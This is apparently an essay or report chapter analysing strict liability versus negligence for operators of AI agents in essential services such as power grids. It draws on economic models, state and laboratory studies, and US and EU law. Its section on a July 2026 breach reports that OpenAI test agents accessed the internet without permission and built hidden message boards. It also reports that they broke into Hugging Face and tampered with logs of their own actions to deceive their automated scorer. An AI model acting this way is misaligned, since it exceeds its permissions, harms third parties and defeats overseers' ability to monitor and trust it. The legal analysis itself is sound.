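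Most victims of a blackout are the utility's own customers, which matters in Shavell's model. If customers know the risk, they allow for it when they decide how much to buy, and negligence can work as well as strict liability. If they misjudge the risk, negligence leads them to buy too much or too little. A household can hardly know how often its utility's AI agent will fail, and it often has no other supplier, so its position is closer to the pedestrian's. A regulated utility may also be able to add damages to its customers' bills, an issue in California's wildfire cases, and this would weaken its incentive to be careful under strict liability.

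### When manual control causes harm too

The example has so far assumed that dispatchers never cause a blackout. Suppose instead that manual control causes $3 million of expected harm a year, and that nobody compensates the victims because the dispatchers take reasonable care. The agent, with its check, causes $2 million, so it is now safer as well as cheaper. Switching to it saves the company $1 million a year and spares the public another $1 million of harm, so society gains $2 million a year.

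| Liability rule | Company's yearly gain from switching | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence for both methods | +$1 million | Switches to the agent |
| Strict liability for the agent only | −$1 million | Keeps manual control |
| Strict liability for both methods | +$2 million | Switches to the agent |

Strict liability for AI alone would keep the company from switching to the agent, because it would pay for blackouts the agent causes but not for those under its current method. If strict liability covered both methods, switching would cut the company's damages from $3 million to $2 million, and its total gain would equal society's.

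A strict rule for operators should therefore cover harm from running the service, whichever method the operator uses. Otherwise, it may protect the more dangerous method. Under such a rule, the legislature also doesn't need to know which method is safer, because the operator has the best information about that and will pay if it chooses badly.

The distortion is smaller where operators already pay for some of the harm from manual control, such as harm caused by a careless dispatcher. In the example, strict liability for the agent alone no longer deters the company from switching if it already pays for more than $1 million of the $3 million. But for many American blackouts, tariffs exclude claims for ordinary carelessness, so the company probably pays for very little of the harm, and a strict rule for AI alone would do the most damage where such tariffs apply.

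Li and colleagues would reserve strict liability for operators whose AI systems are ultrahazardous, because elsewhere it would add little deterrence and might curb useful activities. In Shavell's model, strict liability stops only activities that cost society more than they are worth, but this result holds only if the operator receives all the benefits of the activity. If an AI agent prevents blackouts that the company would not have had to pay for, much of the benefit goes to the public, and the company has no financial reason to consider that part.

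The American exemption from strict liability for activities in common usage could create the same distortion, because it would cover manual control of a grid but not autonomous control while autonomous control was still rare. Shavell's later argument against the exemption should therefore appeal to companies that want to introduce safer AI, as well as to accident victims.

Extending strict liability to the method that AI replaces is more realistic in some services than in others. Germany already holds operators strictly liable for fallen power lines, however they control the lines. But a legislature would hesitate to make hospitals pay for every diagnosis that a careful doctor missed, since that would change all of medical liability to regulate one kind of software. Negligence for both methods may be better for hospitals, but a hospital could then save money by adopting software somewhat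 more dangerous than the staff it replaces, as long as it used the software with reasonable care.

### Toxic spills under different state laws

American states offer one of the few chances to compare the two rules in practice. Most have passed "mini-Superfund" laws, which make polluters clean up hazardous waste sites that the federal Superfund programme does not cover. Some of these laws impose strict liability and others require proof of negligence. Twenty-seven states had strict liability in 1987, and forty had it by 1995.

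Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, studied chemical spills at industrial plants in all fifty states and the District of Columbia. They counted the people injured because many reports to the federal government lacked a usable figure for the quantity spilled. In their simplest comparison, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states with negligence. When they allowed for permanent differences between states, the gap shrank to about 40 percent.

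This does not mean that strict liability caused the injuries, because states may have adopted it in response to serious spills. Past spills and injuries did help to predict which states would adopt it. Alberini and Austin allowed for this by first estimating how likely each state was to adopt strict liability, and then using that estimate to explain its injuries. The result reversed, and strict liability was now associated with about half as many injuries. Among only the states that had strict liability, they found a slower improvement of roughly 10 percent in five years.

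The later versions reach the same conclusion. In the journal version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (2002) report that strict liability made releases rarer and less severe. In the abstract of a working paper, Austin and Alberini (2001) add that this finding depends on accounting for the fact that states chose their own liability rules.

This result depends heavily on a statistical correction, which is reliable only if the facts that predict a state's choice of law do not affect its later injuries in some other way. Past spills may not meet this condition, because a state with dangerous plants one year will probably still have them the next. Alberini and Austin also suggest in *On and Off the Liability Bandwagon* that states without strict liability may have had less money for environmental problems or been reluctant to discourage business. The average state had only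 13 injuries a year, and the number varied so much that a few bad accidents could influence the results. The research gives a good reason to distrust the simple comparison, but only moderate support for the view that strict liability reduced injuries.

Plant size also mattered. In states with strict liability, a 1 percent increase in the number of plants with fewer than twenty employees was associated with about 1.2 percent more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no clear difference. In states with negligence, injuries rose with the number of larger plants instead. Alberini and Austin consider this consistent with large companies handing dangerous work to small ones that had few assets to lose. If the law made a utility itself liable for running its service, the utility could not escape liability by hiring a small AI supplier.

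### Workplace accidents after the change to no-fault compensation

Early in the twentieth century, an injured American worker generally had to prove that the employer had been negligent to get compensation. Between 1911 and 1921, forty-three states replaced this rule with workers' compensation (Fishback and Kantor 2000, *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*). Employers now had to pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, which *The Irony of Reform* (Fishback 2006) calls a form of strict liability.

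The effect on safety differed between industries. Fishback and Kantor describe a study by Chelius of twenty-six states between 1900 and 1940, which found that the new workers' compensation laws reduced deaths from machinery. Buffum reanalysed the data with more control variables and found smaller reductions that might have been due to chance. But in coal mining, Fishback's data from twenty-three coal states for 1903 to 1930 show a death rate about 28 percent higher under workers' compensation, after allowing for factors such as mining regulations and the price of coal.

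Fishback and Kantor think the explanation depends on who could prevent the accidents cheaply. A factory owner could fit guards around blades and gears, and a foreman could check on sixty workers in two hours. Coal miners worked in scattered underground rooms and were paid by the ton. A miner had to decide whether to prop up the roof or finish loading the car first. Once miners could count on compensation, they had more reason to take the risk and work faster. Mine owners would have needed many more supervisors to stop them, and it was cheaper to pay the claims.

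A utility can control much of the risk from its AI agent by restricting what the agent does and recording every action. Its customers cannot cause a blackout by being careless, although some may prepare less well for one if they expect compensation. But a utility that cannot retrain the model has less control over faults inside it, and might find it cheaper to pay for an occasional blackout than to prevent one. Strict liability would then compensate the victims without reducing the risk, unless the utility stopped using the agent or pressed the developer to improve it.

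When the rule changed, the share of wages or payroll that went to accident victims also rose by between 75 and 200 percent. That increase alone gave employers a stronger reason to prevent accidents, so the history doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. Some employers also recovered part of the cost by paying lower wages to workers without a union, but a company can't recover costs that way from strangers it injures.

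Modern estimates suggest a larger benefit, but they don't compare strict liability with negligence. In *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, Moore and Viscusi (1989) combined a 1982 household survey with federal data on deaths at work and estimated that the death rate would rise by more than 20 percent without workers' compensation. In Econlib's *Job Safety*, Viscusi gives a figure of 27 percent and explains that it assumes nothing would replace the system, neither lawsuits nor higher pay for dangerous jobs. Because the estimate compares no-fault compensation with no compensation, it shows that making employers pay can save lives, but not that strict liability saves more lives than negligence.

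Viscusi adds that insurance premiums follow an employer's own injury record most closely at large firms. If AI insurance worked the same way, strict liability would give a large utility a stronger incentive to be careful than a small water company whose premium hardly depended on its own accidents.

### Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can change the liability rule and keep everything else the same. Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart (2012), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, let participants spend money to reduce the chance of an accident that would harm third parties, as a blackout often does. Strict liability and negligence were equally effective, as Shavell's model predicts for precautions, and both worked better than no liability. But liability made much less difference than the theory predicted, because many participants invested in safety even when they would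 not have to pay for an accident.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990), participants chose their level of care better under a negligence rule that set the standard at the efficient level than under strict liability. They had many levels to choose from, whereas Angelova and colleagues offered only two. Participants may have done better under negligence because they could follow the standard, while under strict liability they had to work out how much care to take. Operators of AI agents do not yet have such a standard, so negligence may not give them this advantage for some years. The experiment also had no real victim, only financial consequences for the participant.

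In *Laws and Norms*, an experiment by Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, participants chose between actions that benefited themselves but could impose losses on strangers. Liability made them more considerate even when enforcement was too weak to deter them financially, and the effect appeared to be stronger under strict liability. People may treat a duty to pay as a sign that harming others is wrong. A utility's board might not respond in the same way, since it also has to satisfy shareholders and regulators.

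### Safety research and innovation

Shavell gives a reason to expect strict liability to speed up research into safety, although a common objection is that it slows innovation. Courts judge whether a company took suitable precautions, but they rarely decide how much it should have spent on research. A company liable only for carelessness therefore has too little reason to look for better precautions.

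Suppose that research costing the grid company $0.3 million a year would reduce the agent's remaining chance of causing a blackout from 1 percent to 0.25 percent. Expected harm would fall from $2 million to $0.5 million a year. Under strict liability, the agent would go from losing the company $1 million a year to earning it $0.2 million (2.5 − 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.3), so the company has a reason to pay for the research. Under negligence, the company already gains $1 million a year from the agent, and the research would only add to its costs.

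Strict liability would delay the agent in this example, but the company would eventually introduce a safer one. The delay is more harmful if developers can improve the agent only by observing it in real use. A company could reduce this problem by running the agent with human approval, as the California grid operator does, or by letting it act alone only in calm weather. Neither arrangement would give engineers much experience of the agent acting alone in a storm, so some improvements might still come later than under negligence.

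Strict liability also might not lead to enough research. If the grid company published a better method of testing agents, other utilities could use it without sharing the cost. A developer that supplies many utilities can recover its research costs more easily, which is a reason to leave some liability with developers.

There is only modest historical evidence on whether strict liability makes operators more careful. Fishback and Kantor report that after the change to workers' compensation, manufacturers discovered they could prevent many accidents by adding hand and foot guards to machines. This suggests that liability can make companies look for simple safety improvements, but not that it produces advances as difficult as making a trained model reliable. Bertolini, in a study for the European Parliament, found no evidence that product liability had increased spending on safety.

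### Learning from incidents or hiding them

Operators have to investigate failures to prevent new ones, but an investigation can also create evidence against the operator. Under negligence, a claimant has to prove carelessness, and may be able to do so with an internal report that traces the failure to poor supervision. Rule 407 keeps later improvements out of evidence, but American judges have generally not extended it to internal reports. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer that the company not write such reports.

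Under strict liability, a company must pay even if its supervision was excellent, so a report that finds poor supervision hurts it less. The company can investigate openly, which may help it avoid the next accident. But a report that identifies the AI agent as the cause still helps the victims, and the company must now pay for accidents it could have defended itself against under negligence. It therefore has less reason to hide its carelessness and more reason to hide its causal role. For example, a utility may be able to hide what its agent did in the minutes before a blackout, though it cannot hide the blackout itself.

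Compensation without fault can encourage victims to report accidents. Workers' compensation led to a huge increase in reports of nonfatal accidents and a much smaller increase in reports of deaths, which were harder to conceal. Injured workers who would probably have received nothing under negligence now had a reason to report their injuries. Strict liability would give customers who lose money in a blackout a similar reason. But they could not report an unsafe command that a dispatcher cancelled in time, because they would never know about it. Engineers can learn a lot from such near misses, but they depend on the operator to report them.

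Companies may also describe their risks misleadingly when the description affects what they pay. Makowsky and Bacon (2023) studied federal investigations of workplace accidents and found evidence that many employers lower their workers' compensation premiums by classifying workers under safer occupations than their tasks justify. If a utility were strictly liable only for harm caused by AI, it could gain in a similar way by recording an AI agent's mistake as human error or an equipment fault. The dispute between Amazon and the Financial Times over Amazon's 2025 interruption shows that the cause of a failure can be hard to agree on.

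Extending strict liability to manual control would remove this reason to relabel accidents, because the utility would owe the same compensation whether a dispatcher or an AI agent caused the blackout. It would not make the utility disclose near misses, for which it owes no compensation under either rule. Regulators would have to separately require utilities to report near misses and penalize concealment.

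Legislatures could also protect operators that report near misses. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. A similar system for critical services could keep near-miss reports out of later lawsuits. Under negligence, this would deprive victims of evidence they might need to show that the operator had ignored earlier warnings. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that, so protecting the reports would harm them much less.

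## What happens when the cause of a failure cannot be established

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills, but neither company realised whose they were until a week after the intrusion ended. Both companies later published what they had known and when, so the breach shows in unusual detail how a victim can come to prove who caused a failure. It is an imperfect example, because Hugging Face is not a critical system like a power grid and OpenAI was both the developer and the operator.

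### How the two companies traced the breach

OpenAI had early warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call let the test continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage inside OpenAI. The leaders who handled it did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May, and OpenAI repaired the system and resumed testing.

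The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it had recorded more than 17,000 events and reported the attack to law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used. Its chief executive suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated, but Cameron points out in *The five-day gap* that a suspicion doesn't identify anyone.

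On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's technical report describes how the company discovered its connection to the attack over the next three days. An alert on 19 July led it to investigate unusual activity on its own systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI had traced to its own agents. OpenAI announced its responsibility the next day.

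OpenAI and Hugging Face each held half of the proof. If OpenAI had deleted its files or said nothing, Hugging Face might have had a suspicion but been unable to identify a defendant. Public authorities have stronger tools for obtaining evidence. Alabama's attorney general, for example, subpoenaed OpenAI in August. A private victim can usually demand a company's documents only after suing it, which is difficult without knowing which company to sue.

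OpenAI's admission establishes that its agents carried out the intrusion. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would still have to prove its losses and persuade a court that the rule covers stolen data and the cost of repairs. Under negligence, it would also have to prove that OpenAI was careless and that the carelessness led to the breach.

The evidence of carelessness looks fairly strong. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that it had intentionally left its usual safeguards off to measure what the models could do. Zick (2026), in *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, argues that running such a test in an environment that could not contain it begins to look like a lack of reasonable care. Zick also thinks negligence fits the case better than the federal computer fraud statute, which requires intent.

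Showing that a particular lapse caused the breach is harder. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI should have stopped the test on 27 June. OpenAI could reply that an earlier repair would have failed too, because its repairs in early July did not last long. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the agents rebuilt their message board two days after the company cleared it. Hugging Face could answer that a careful company would have ended the test instead of repairing the system and carrying on.

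There is little independent evidence on this question. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The earlier warnings matter most to a negligence claim, and a court would have to start from OpenAI's own account of them.

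### How doubt about proof affects care

After a blackout, victims may be less able than Hugging Face was to establish the cause. An operator that expects to escape some claims has less reason to prevent accidents. The grid company's independent check costs $1.5 million a year and cuts its agent's expected harm from $4 million to $2 million. Let r be the chance that victims can prove that the agent caused a blackout, and let f be the chance that, having proved this, they can also prove the company was at fault.

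Under strict liability, the company expects to pay 4r million dollars a year without the check and 2r million with it. It installs the check if

2r ≥ 1.5, so r ≥ 0.75

This assumes that the agent saves enough money for the company to use it in any case. In the earlier example, where the savings are $2.5 million, the company would stop using the agent once r passed 0.625, which also protects the public.

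Under negligence, suppose that courts never find a careful operator at fault, and that a careless one pays for every blackout that victims trace to its agent. The company then expects to pay 4rf million without the check and nothing with it. It installs the check if

4rf ≥ 1.5, so rf ≥ 0.375

| Chance of proving fault (f) | Lowest r at which negligence works | Lowest r at which strict liability works |
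|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Below 0.375 | None | 0.75 |

When f is above 0.5, negligence leads the company to carry out the check over a wider range of r than strict liability does, and the reverse holds when f is below 0.5. This is because under strict liability the company still pays for the blackouts that the check fails to stop, so the check saves it only half of its damages. Under negligence, taking care removes all of the company's liability, including for those blackouts.

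The dividing line is 0.5 only because this check prevents half of the harm. If it prevented 90 percent, strict liability would have the wider range until f reached 0.9. Doubt about fault therefore strengthens the case for strict liability most when precautions are very effective.

The result for negligence also depends on its two assumptions. Courts sometimes blame careful defendants, especially when judging a complicated decision after a disaster. If f is 0.6 and a company that has installed the check still faces a 0.3 chance that a court will wrongly find it careless, its saving from the check falls from 2.4r to 1.8r million. Then r must reach 0.83 instead of 0.625, and strict liability works over a wider range than negligence.

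The other assumption is more doubtful. A careless company is supposed to pay only for harm that care would have prevented, as with the attendant missing from the barge *Anna C*. The legal scholar Marcel Kahan showed in 1989 that this limit removes the extra incentive negligence gives companies to take care. If courts could always tell which blackouts the check would have stopped, the careless grid company would pay for only half of them. It would then install the check only if rf reached 0.75, and strict liability would always do at least as well as negligence. If courts could never tell, victims might lose every case, because they must show that the check would more likely than not have stopped the blackout, and it had only an even chance of doing so. Negligence keeps its advantage only where judges are lenient about proof that the missing check caused the blackout.

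When r is 0.3, neither rule leads the company to install the check, even if victims are certain to prove fault. A legislature that expects many blackouts of unknown cause would therefore achieve more by improving victims' chances of proving their case than by choosing between the two rules.

### Inferring the cause from the accident itself

The oldest doctrine that helps victims is *res ipsa loquitur*, a presumption of carelessness. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from the upper floor of a shop and hit a passer-by. He could not show why it had fallen, but the court thought that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone is careless. The doctrine raises f but has little effect on r, since nobody doubted whose barrel it was.

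Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes a modern version for AI. If a model does something much like a crime, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect, the claimant could reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify, but a poor switching decision during a storm might not. In either case the claimant must first show whose model it was, which Hugging Face could not have done on 16 July.

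One American court went further and applied the doctrine to a whole group of defendants. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious, he could not tell which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The Supreme Court of California required everyone who had been in charge of him to explain what had happened. At the retrial the staff testified that they had noticed nothing, and the judge held all the remaining defendants liable.

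The same method could press the grid company, its software supplier and the model's developer to explain a blackout, because they hold the records and the customer has none. But some of the people who paid in *Ybarra* had presumably done nothing wrong. The group was also well defined, and the patient had played no part in the operation, whereas a victim of an AI failure may have been more involved. Cameron notes that OpenAI, a software vendor and Hugging Face each supplied or controlled part of the boundary that failed in July, and one of the three was also the victim.

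### Several possible culprits

*Summers v. Tice* (1948) deals with harm that any of a few careless people could have caused. Charles Summers was hunting quail with two companions when both fired in his direction. Birdshot struck his eye and lip, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from. California's Supreme Court held both men liable unless one could prove that he had not fired the shot that blinded the eye. It reasoned that both had been careless, and that an innocent man should not go without compensation because two wrongdoers had made proof impossible.

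The rule in *Summers* would work if two neighbouring utilities carelessly let their agents reroute power at the same moment and a line between them failed. It doesn't help if the other possible cause is lightning, or if only one of several suppliers made a mistake, because it requires every possible cause to be a defendant's careless act. In *Summers* the only doubt was which careless act did the damage, but victims of an AI failure may not know who was careless.

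Courts have also dealt with cases where there were too many possible defendants to sue them all. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman alleged that her tumours were caused by DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. She could not find out which of around 200 manufacturers had supplied it. The California Supreme Court let her sue if she brought in the makers of a substantial share of the market, and each would pay in proportion to its share. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), it confirmed that no company would owe more than its own share, so victims bear the portion of the loss assigned to companies they cannot sue.

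Market share works as a measure of probability for DES because companies made the drug to a single formula and each company's pills carried about the same risk. AI models differ too much for this, so a developer with 30 percent of sales might cause 5 percent of the accidents, or 60 percent. The July breach is an extreme example, since the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to sell and that had no market share. The approach is more plausible where many operators run copies of one model and the only doubt is which copy did the damage.

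### Liability in proportion to probability

Courts usually award full damages if the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and nothing otherwise. Shavell's 1985 paper *Uncertainty over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* examines how this threshold affects incentives. An injurer whose activity is always slightly less likely than the alternatives to have caused the harm never pays, while one whose activity is always slightly more likely pays for all of it, including harm it did not cause. If each injurer instead paid damages multiplied by the probability that it was the cause, its payments would on average equal the harm it does.

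Suppose that storms and worn equipment have a 3 percent chance each year of causing a blackout on the company's grid, and that the agent without its check adds another 2 percent. Each blackout costs $200 million, and no one can tell from the evidence which kind it was. The agent then causes 2 in every 5 blackouts, so the probability that it caused any given one is 40 percent.

Under the usual threshold, victims lose every case and the company saves money by leaving out the check. Under Shavell's rule, the company pays 40 percent of $200 million, or $80 million, after every blackout. Blackouts have a 5 percent chance a year, so its expected annual payment is $4 million, which equals the expected annual harm its agent causes.

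With the check, the agent's chance of causing a blackout falls to 1 percent a year and its share of all blackouts to 25 percent. The company now pays $50 million after each blackout, and the chance of a blackout from any cause is 4 percent a year, so its expected damages are $2 million a year. The check reduces expected damages by $2 million and costs $1.5 million, so the company installs it.

This works only if the court revises its estimate after the company installs the check. If the court kept using 40 percent, the company would pay $3.2 million a year. The check would then save it only $0.8 million, and the company would not buy it. Since large blackouts are rare, the estimate would come from simulations and rival experts. A careful company therefore has to be able to show how much its care reduced the risk.

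Proportional liability also pays every victim the wrong amount, because victims of the agent and victims of a storm both get 40 percent of their losses. This may not matter much to a supermarket chain that suffers several blackouts over the years, but it matters to someone who suffers one serious injury. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), Britain's House of Lords applied proportional liability to mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, and made each careless employer pay only for its share of the risk. Many of the employers had gone out of business, so families stood to lose part of their compensation. Within three months Parliament restored full liability for that disease.

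Some American courts allow medical claims for "loss of chance". In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had cut a patient's chance of survival from 39 to 25 percent. The patient would probably have died anyway, but Washington's Supreme Court let the family's claim go to a jury. In states that recognise the doctrine, damages often reflect the size of the lost chance. It could suit cases where a hospital's AI system overlooked a tumour, because medical statistics can supply the percentages, but no comparable statistics exist for AI agents on power grids.

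### Europe's presumptions of causation

The European Commission's withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have kept liability based on fault but reduced what victims had to prove. Under Article 3, a court could order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. If a defendant refused, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care. Under Article 4, a court could presume that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did or failed to do.

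The second presumption, in Article 4, covered the link between the defendant's fault and the AI's output, but not the link between the output and the damage. The claimant had to establish the fault, or rely on the presumption from a refusal to disclose, and it had to be reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output. The claimant also had to prove that the output had caused the damage. Suppose the grid company had ignored the developer's instructions for supervising its agent, and a line failed ten minutes after the agent rerouted power. A court could have presumed that better supervision would have changed the agent's decision, but the customer would still have had to prove that the rerouting, and not the heat, brought down the line.

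The new Product Liability Directive goes further, though only for individuals' claims over defective products. Under Article 9, claimants who make a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is millions of lines of machine records.

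Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but eases it in several ways:

- A court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- A court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
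- A court presumes a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point is likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The last is the most useful in AI cases. According to the directive's preamble, claimants should not have to explain how an AI system works internally. A patient injured after an AI system set the wrong drug dose might show that the dose was far outside the normal range and that the injury was typical of an overdose. The manufacturer would then have to show that something else caused the injury.

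The effect of the presumption depends on the meaning of "likely", which the directive does not define. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, so a lower threshold would help claimants there considerably. Irish judges already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so if "likely" means more than 50 percent, the presumption will add little. A claimant who can show only a 40 percent probability might lose in both countries.

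Article 9 also covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A company that kept no record of what its agent did has nothing to disclose, so it does not trigger the presumption against defendants who refuse to disclose evidence.

### Duties to keep logs

The AI Act partly fills this gap. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For critical infrastructure, these duties start in December 2027. Six months is short compared with the three years a claimant generally has to sue under the Product Liability Directive. Article 12 also does not specify what a grid agent must record. The agent's commands and the measurements that led to them would both help an engineer reconstruct a failure, but a log might include only the commands.

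A log is not automatically reliable, either. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood found the OpenAI agents ran a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions, to deceive the automated system that scored their test. An operator should therefore keep the log on a system that its agent cannot alter. Someone also has to read the log. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cites people familiar with OpenAI's practices as saying that its tests produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained inaccuracies but did not identify them.

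American law punishes the destruction of evidence more readily than the failure to create it. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a company only if the company lost them to deprive the other side of their use. The rule also applies only to records the company should have preserved because it expected a lawsuit. A utility that never switched on logging for its AI agent would usually avoid this penalty.

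*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) suggests a better approach. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool in California, and nobody saw how. State law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or put up a sign warning that there was none, and it had done neither. The state's Supreme Court made the motel prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard could have testified about what happened. An AI agent's log would provide similar evidence, so an operator that neglects to keep one should have to prove that its agent did not cause the failure.

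In 2019, the European Commission's expert group recommended a presumption against AI operators when information they had a duty to log is missing, or when they withhold it from the victim. A court would presume whatever the victim needed that information to prove, which could be fault, causation or both. The operator could rebut the presumption with other evidence.

### Which rule rewards good records

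Suppose r is 0.9 with good logs and 0.3 without them, and f is 0.8 in both cases. The table shows what the grid company expects to spend each year on damages and the check, excluding the cost of the logs, if it takes whichever course is cheaper.

| Rule | With logs | Without logs |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $1.5 million, installs the check | $0.96 million, no check |
| Strict liability | $3.3 million, installs the check | $1.2 million, no check |
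| Strict liability, with causation presumed if logs are missing | $3.3 million, installs the check | $9.5 million, installs the check |

Under the first two rules, the company saves money by keeping no logs, and it then skips the check as well. It saves more under strict liability ($2.1 million a year) than under negligence ($0.54 million). A company under strict liability benefits from doubt about causation however careful it has been. Under negligence, a careful company has no liability to hide and may even want logs to prove its care. Strict liability alone is therefore a poor way to get operators to keep records.

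The presumption reverses the incentive. Without logs, the company cannot show which blackouts came from storms or worn equipment, so it pays for all of them. Its expected annual costs are then $6 million for harm from those other causes, $2 million for harm from the agent with its check in place, and $1.5 million for the check itself. Good logs save the company $6.2 million a year, far more than they are likely to cost.

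Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive creates a weaker version of this incentive. A developer with clear records may be able to rebut a presumption, but one with no records may never face the presumption for failing to disclose them. Under proportional liability, the incentive is mixed. After one blackout, a log showing that the agent was not responsible saves the company $50 million, and a log showing that it was costs the company another $150 million. The company would therefore like to keep only the first kind, so a court should treat a selective record as no record.

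Even perfect logs can show that the agent increased the load on a line without showing whether the line would have failed anyway. Engineers can simulate the afternoon with and without the agent's command, and may still disagree about the condition of a worn joint. A presumption decides who loses when the evidence cannot establish the cause, so under the third rule a utility with good records should return to the ordinary burden of proof.

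### Paying for failures the operator did not cause

A legislature could avoid all these disputes by making the operator pay for every blackout on its network, whatever the cause. The grid company would then expect to pay $10 million a year without the check and $8 million with it. The check still reduces its expected payments by $2 million, so the company installs it, and the victims need no experts. The company also has a reason to replace worn equipment, which causes part of the remaining harm.

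The grid company pays $6 million a year for harm that the agent did not cause, including damage from storms that no reasonable precaution could have resisted. If a million customers shared the cost through their bills, each would pay $6 a year for what amounts to compulsory insurance. That insurance may be worth having, but it differs from making a company pay for the risks it creates. It also gives others less reason to prevent failures. If a contractor cuts a cable or a neighbouring utility sets off the failure, the grid company may bear the loss unless it can recover the money from them.

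The rule does more damage if it applies only to operators that use AI. In the earlier comparison with manual control, switching to the agent saved the company $1 million a year and reduced the harm to the public. If a statute made the company pay for every blackout while an AI agent was running, the same switch would cost it $8 million in damages, so it would keep manual control. Like strict liability, the rule would have to cover both methods to avoid this.

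A presumption tied to AI can do the same damage on a smaller scale. If the company has to disprove its agent's role after every storm, and can do so from its logs in five cases out of six, it still pays $1 million a year for accidents caused by other people or bad weather. That is enough to cancel the $1 million it saves by using the agent. A legislature can reduce this cost by requiring the victim first to show some sign that the agent was involved, such as a command affecting the failed line shortly before the blackout. If the operator failed to keep the log that would show such a command, the victim should not have to provide this evidence.

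## California power companies: strict liability in an essential service

Since 1999, California courts have made private power companies pay for property that their equipment burns, whether or not the companies were careless. This is the closest existing test of strict liability for the operators of a critical system. However, the effect of strict liability is hard to isolate because regulators let the companies recover many of their costs from customers, and the state tightened its safety rules just as the largest claims arrived.

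### How a rule for public works reached private utilities

California's constitution requires compensation when the government takes or damages private property for public use. Normally the government starts the process by condemning the land it wants. If it damages property without doing so, the owner can sue for what is called inverse condemnation. *$75k and a Dead Bird*, an article on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, gives the example of a widened freeway that erodes the soil under a neighbour's shed until the shed collapses. The owner does not have to show that the builders were careless.

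Two appeal rulings against Southern California Edison extended this rule to private power companies. In October 1993, strong winds snapped one of Edison's lines, which then touched a higher-voltage line. The surge blew up equipment on another pole and started a brush fire that burned 4,860 acres and about half a dozen homes. A jury found Edison negligent and awarded Virgil and Alice Barham $400,500, but the trial judge rejected their separate claim for inverse condemnation. In *Barham v. Southern California Edison* (1999), the appeal court reversed that rejection. It treated Edison like a public agency because the state had given the company the power to take land for its lines and the lines served the public.

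The Barhams had proved carelessness, although the rule did not require it. In *Pacific Bell v. Southern California Edison* (2012), nobody alleged negligence. A large bird had landed on a utility pole in January 2006, got past the guards Edison had installed, and electrocuted itself. The electrical fault also destroyed telephone equipment worth $74,767.39. Edison asked the court to apply a standard of reasonableness, but the court refused and made Edison pay because the state had granted it a monopoly over an essential public service. Courts have also reasoned that a utility can spread such losses across its customers, according to *Allocating Utility Wildfire Costs* (2019), a report by the California legislature's non-partisan Legislative Analyst's Office.

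The rule covers damage to property, including related losses such as rent. Families of people who die in a fire must use ordinary tort law, which usually means proving negligence.

Property owners must also show that the company's equipment caused the fire. In January 2019, state investigators concluded that the deadliest fire of 2017, the Tubbs fire, had started in a private owner's electrical system and not in the lines of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the state's largest utility. PG&E's shares jumped after the announcement, because a utility is not strictly liable for a fire that someone else's wires started. Victims disputed the finding and won the right to have a jury decide what caused the fire, but PG&E settled before the trial.

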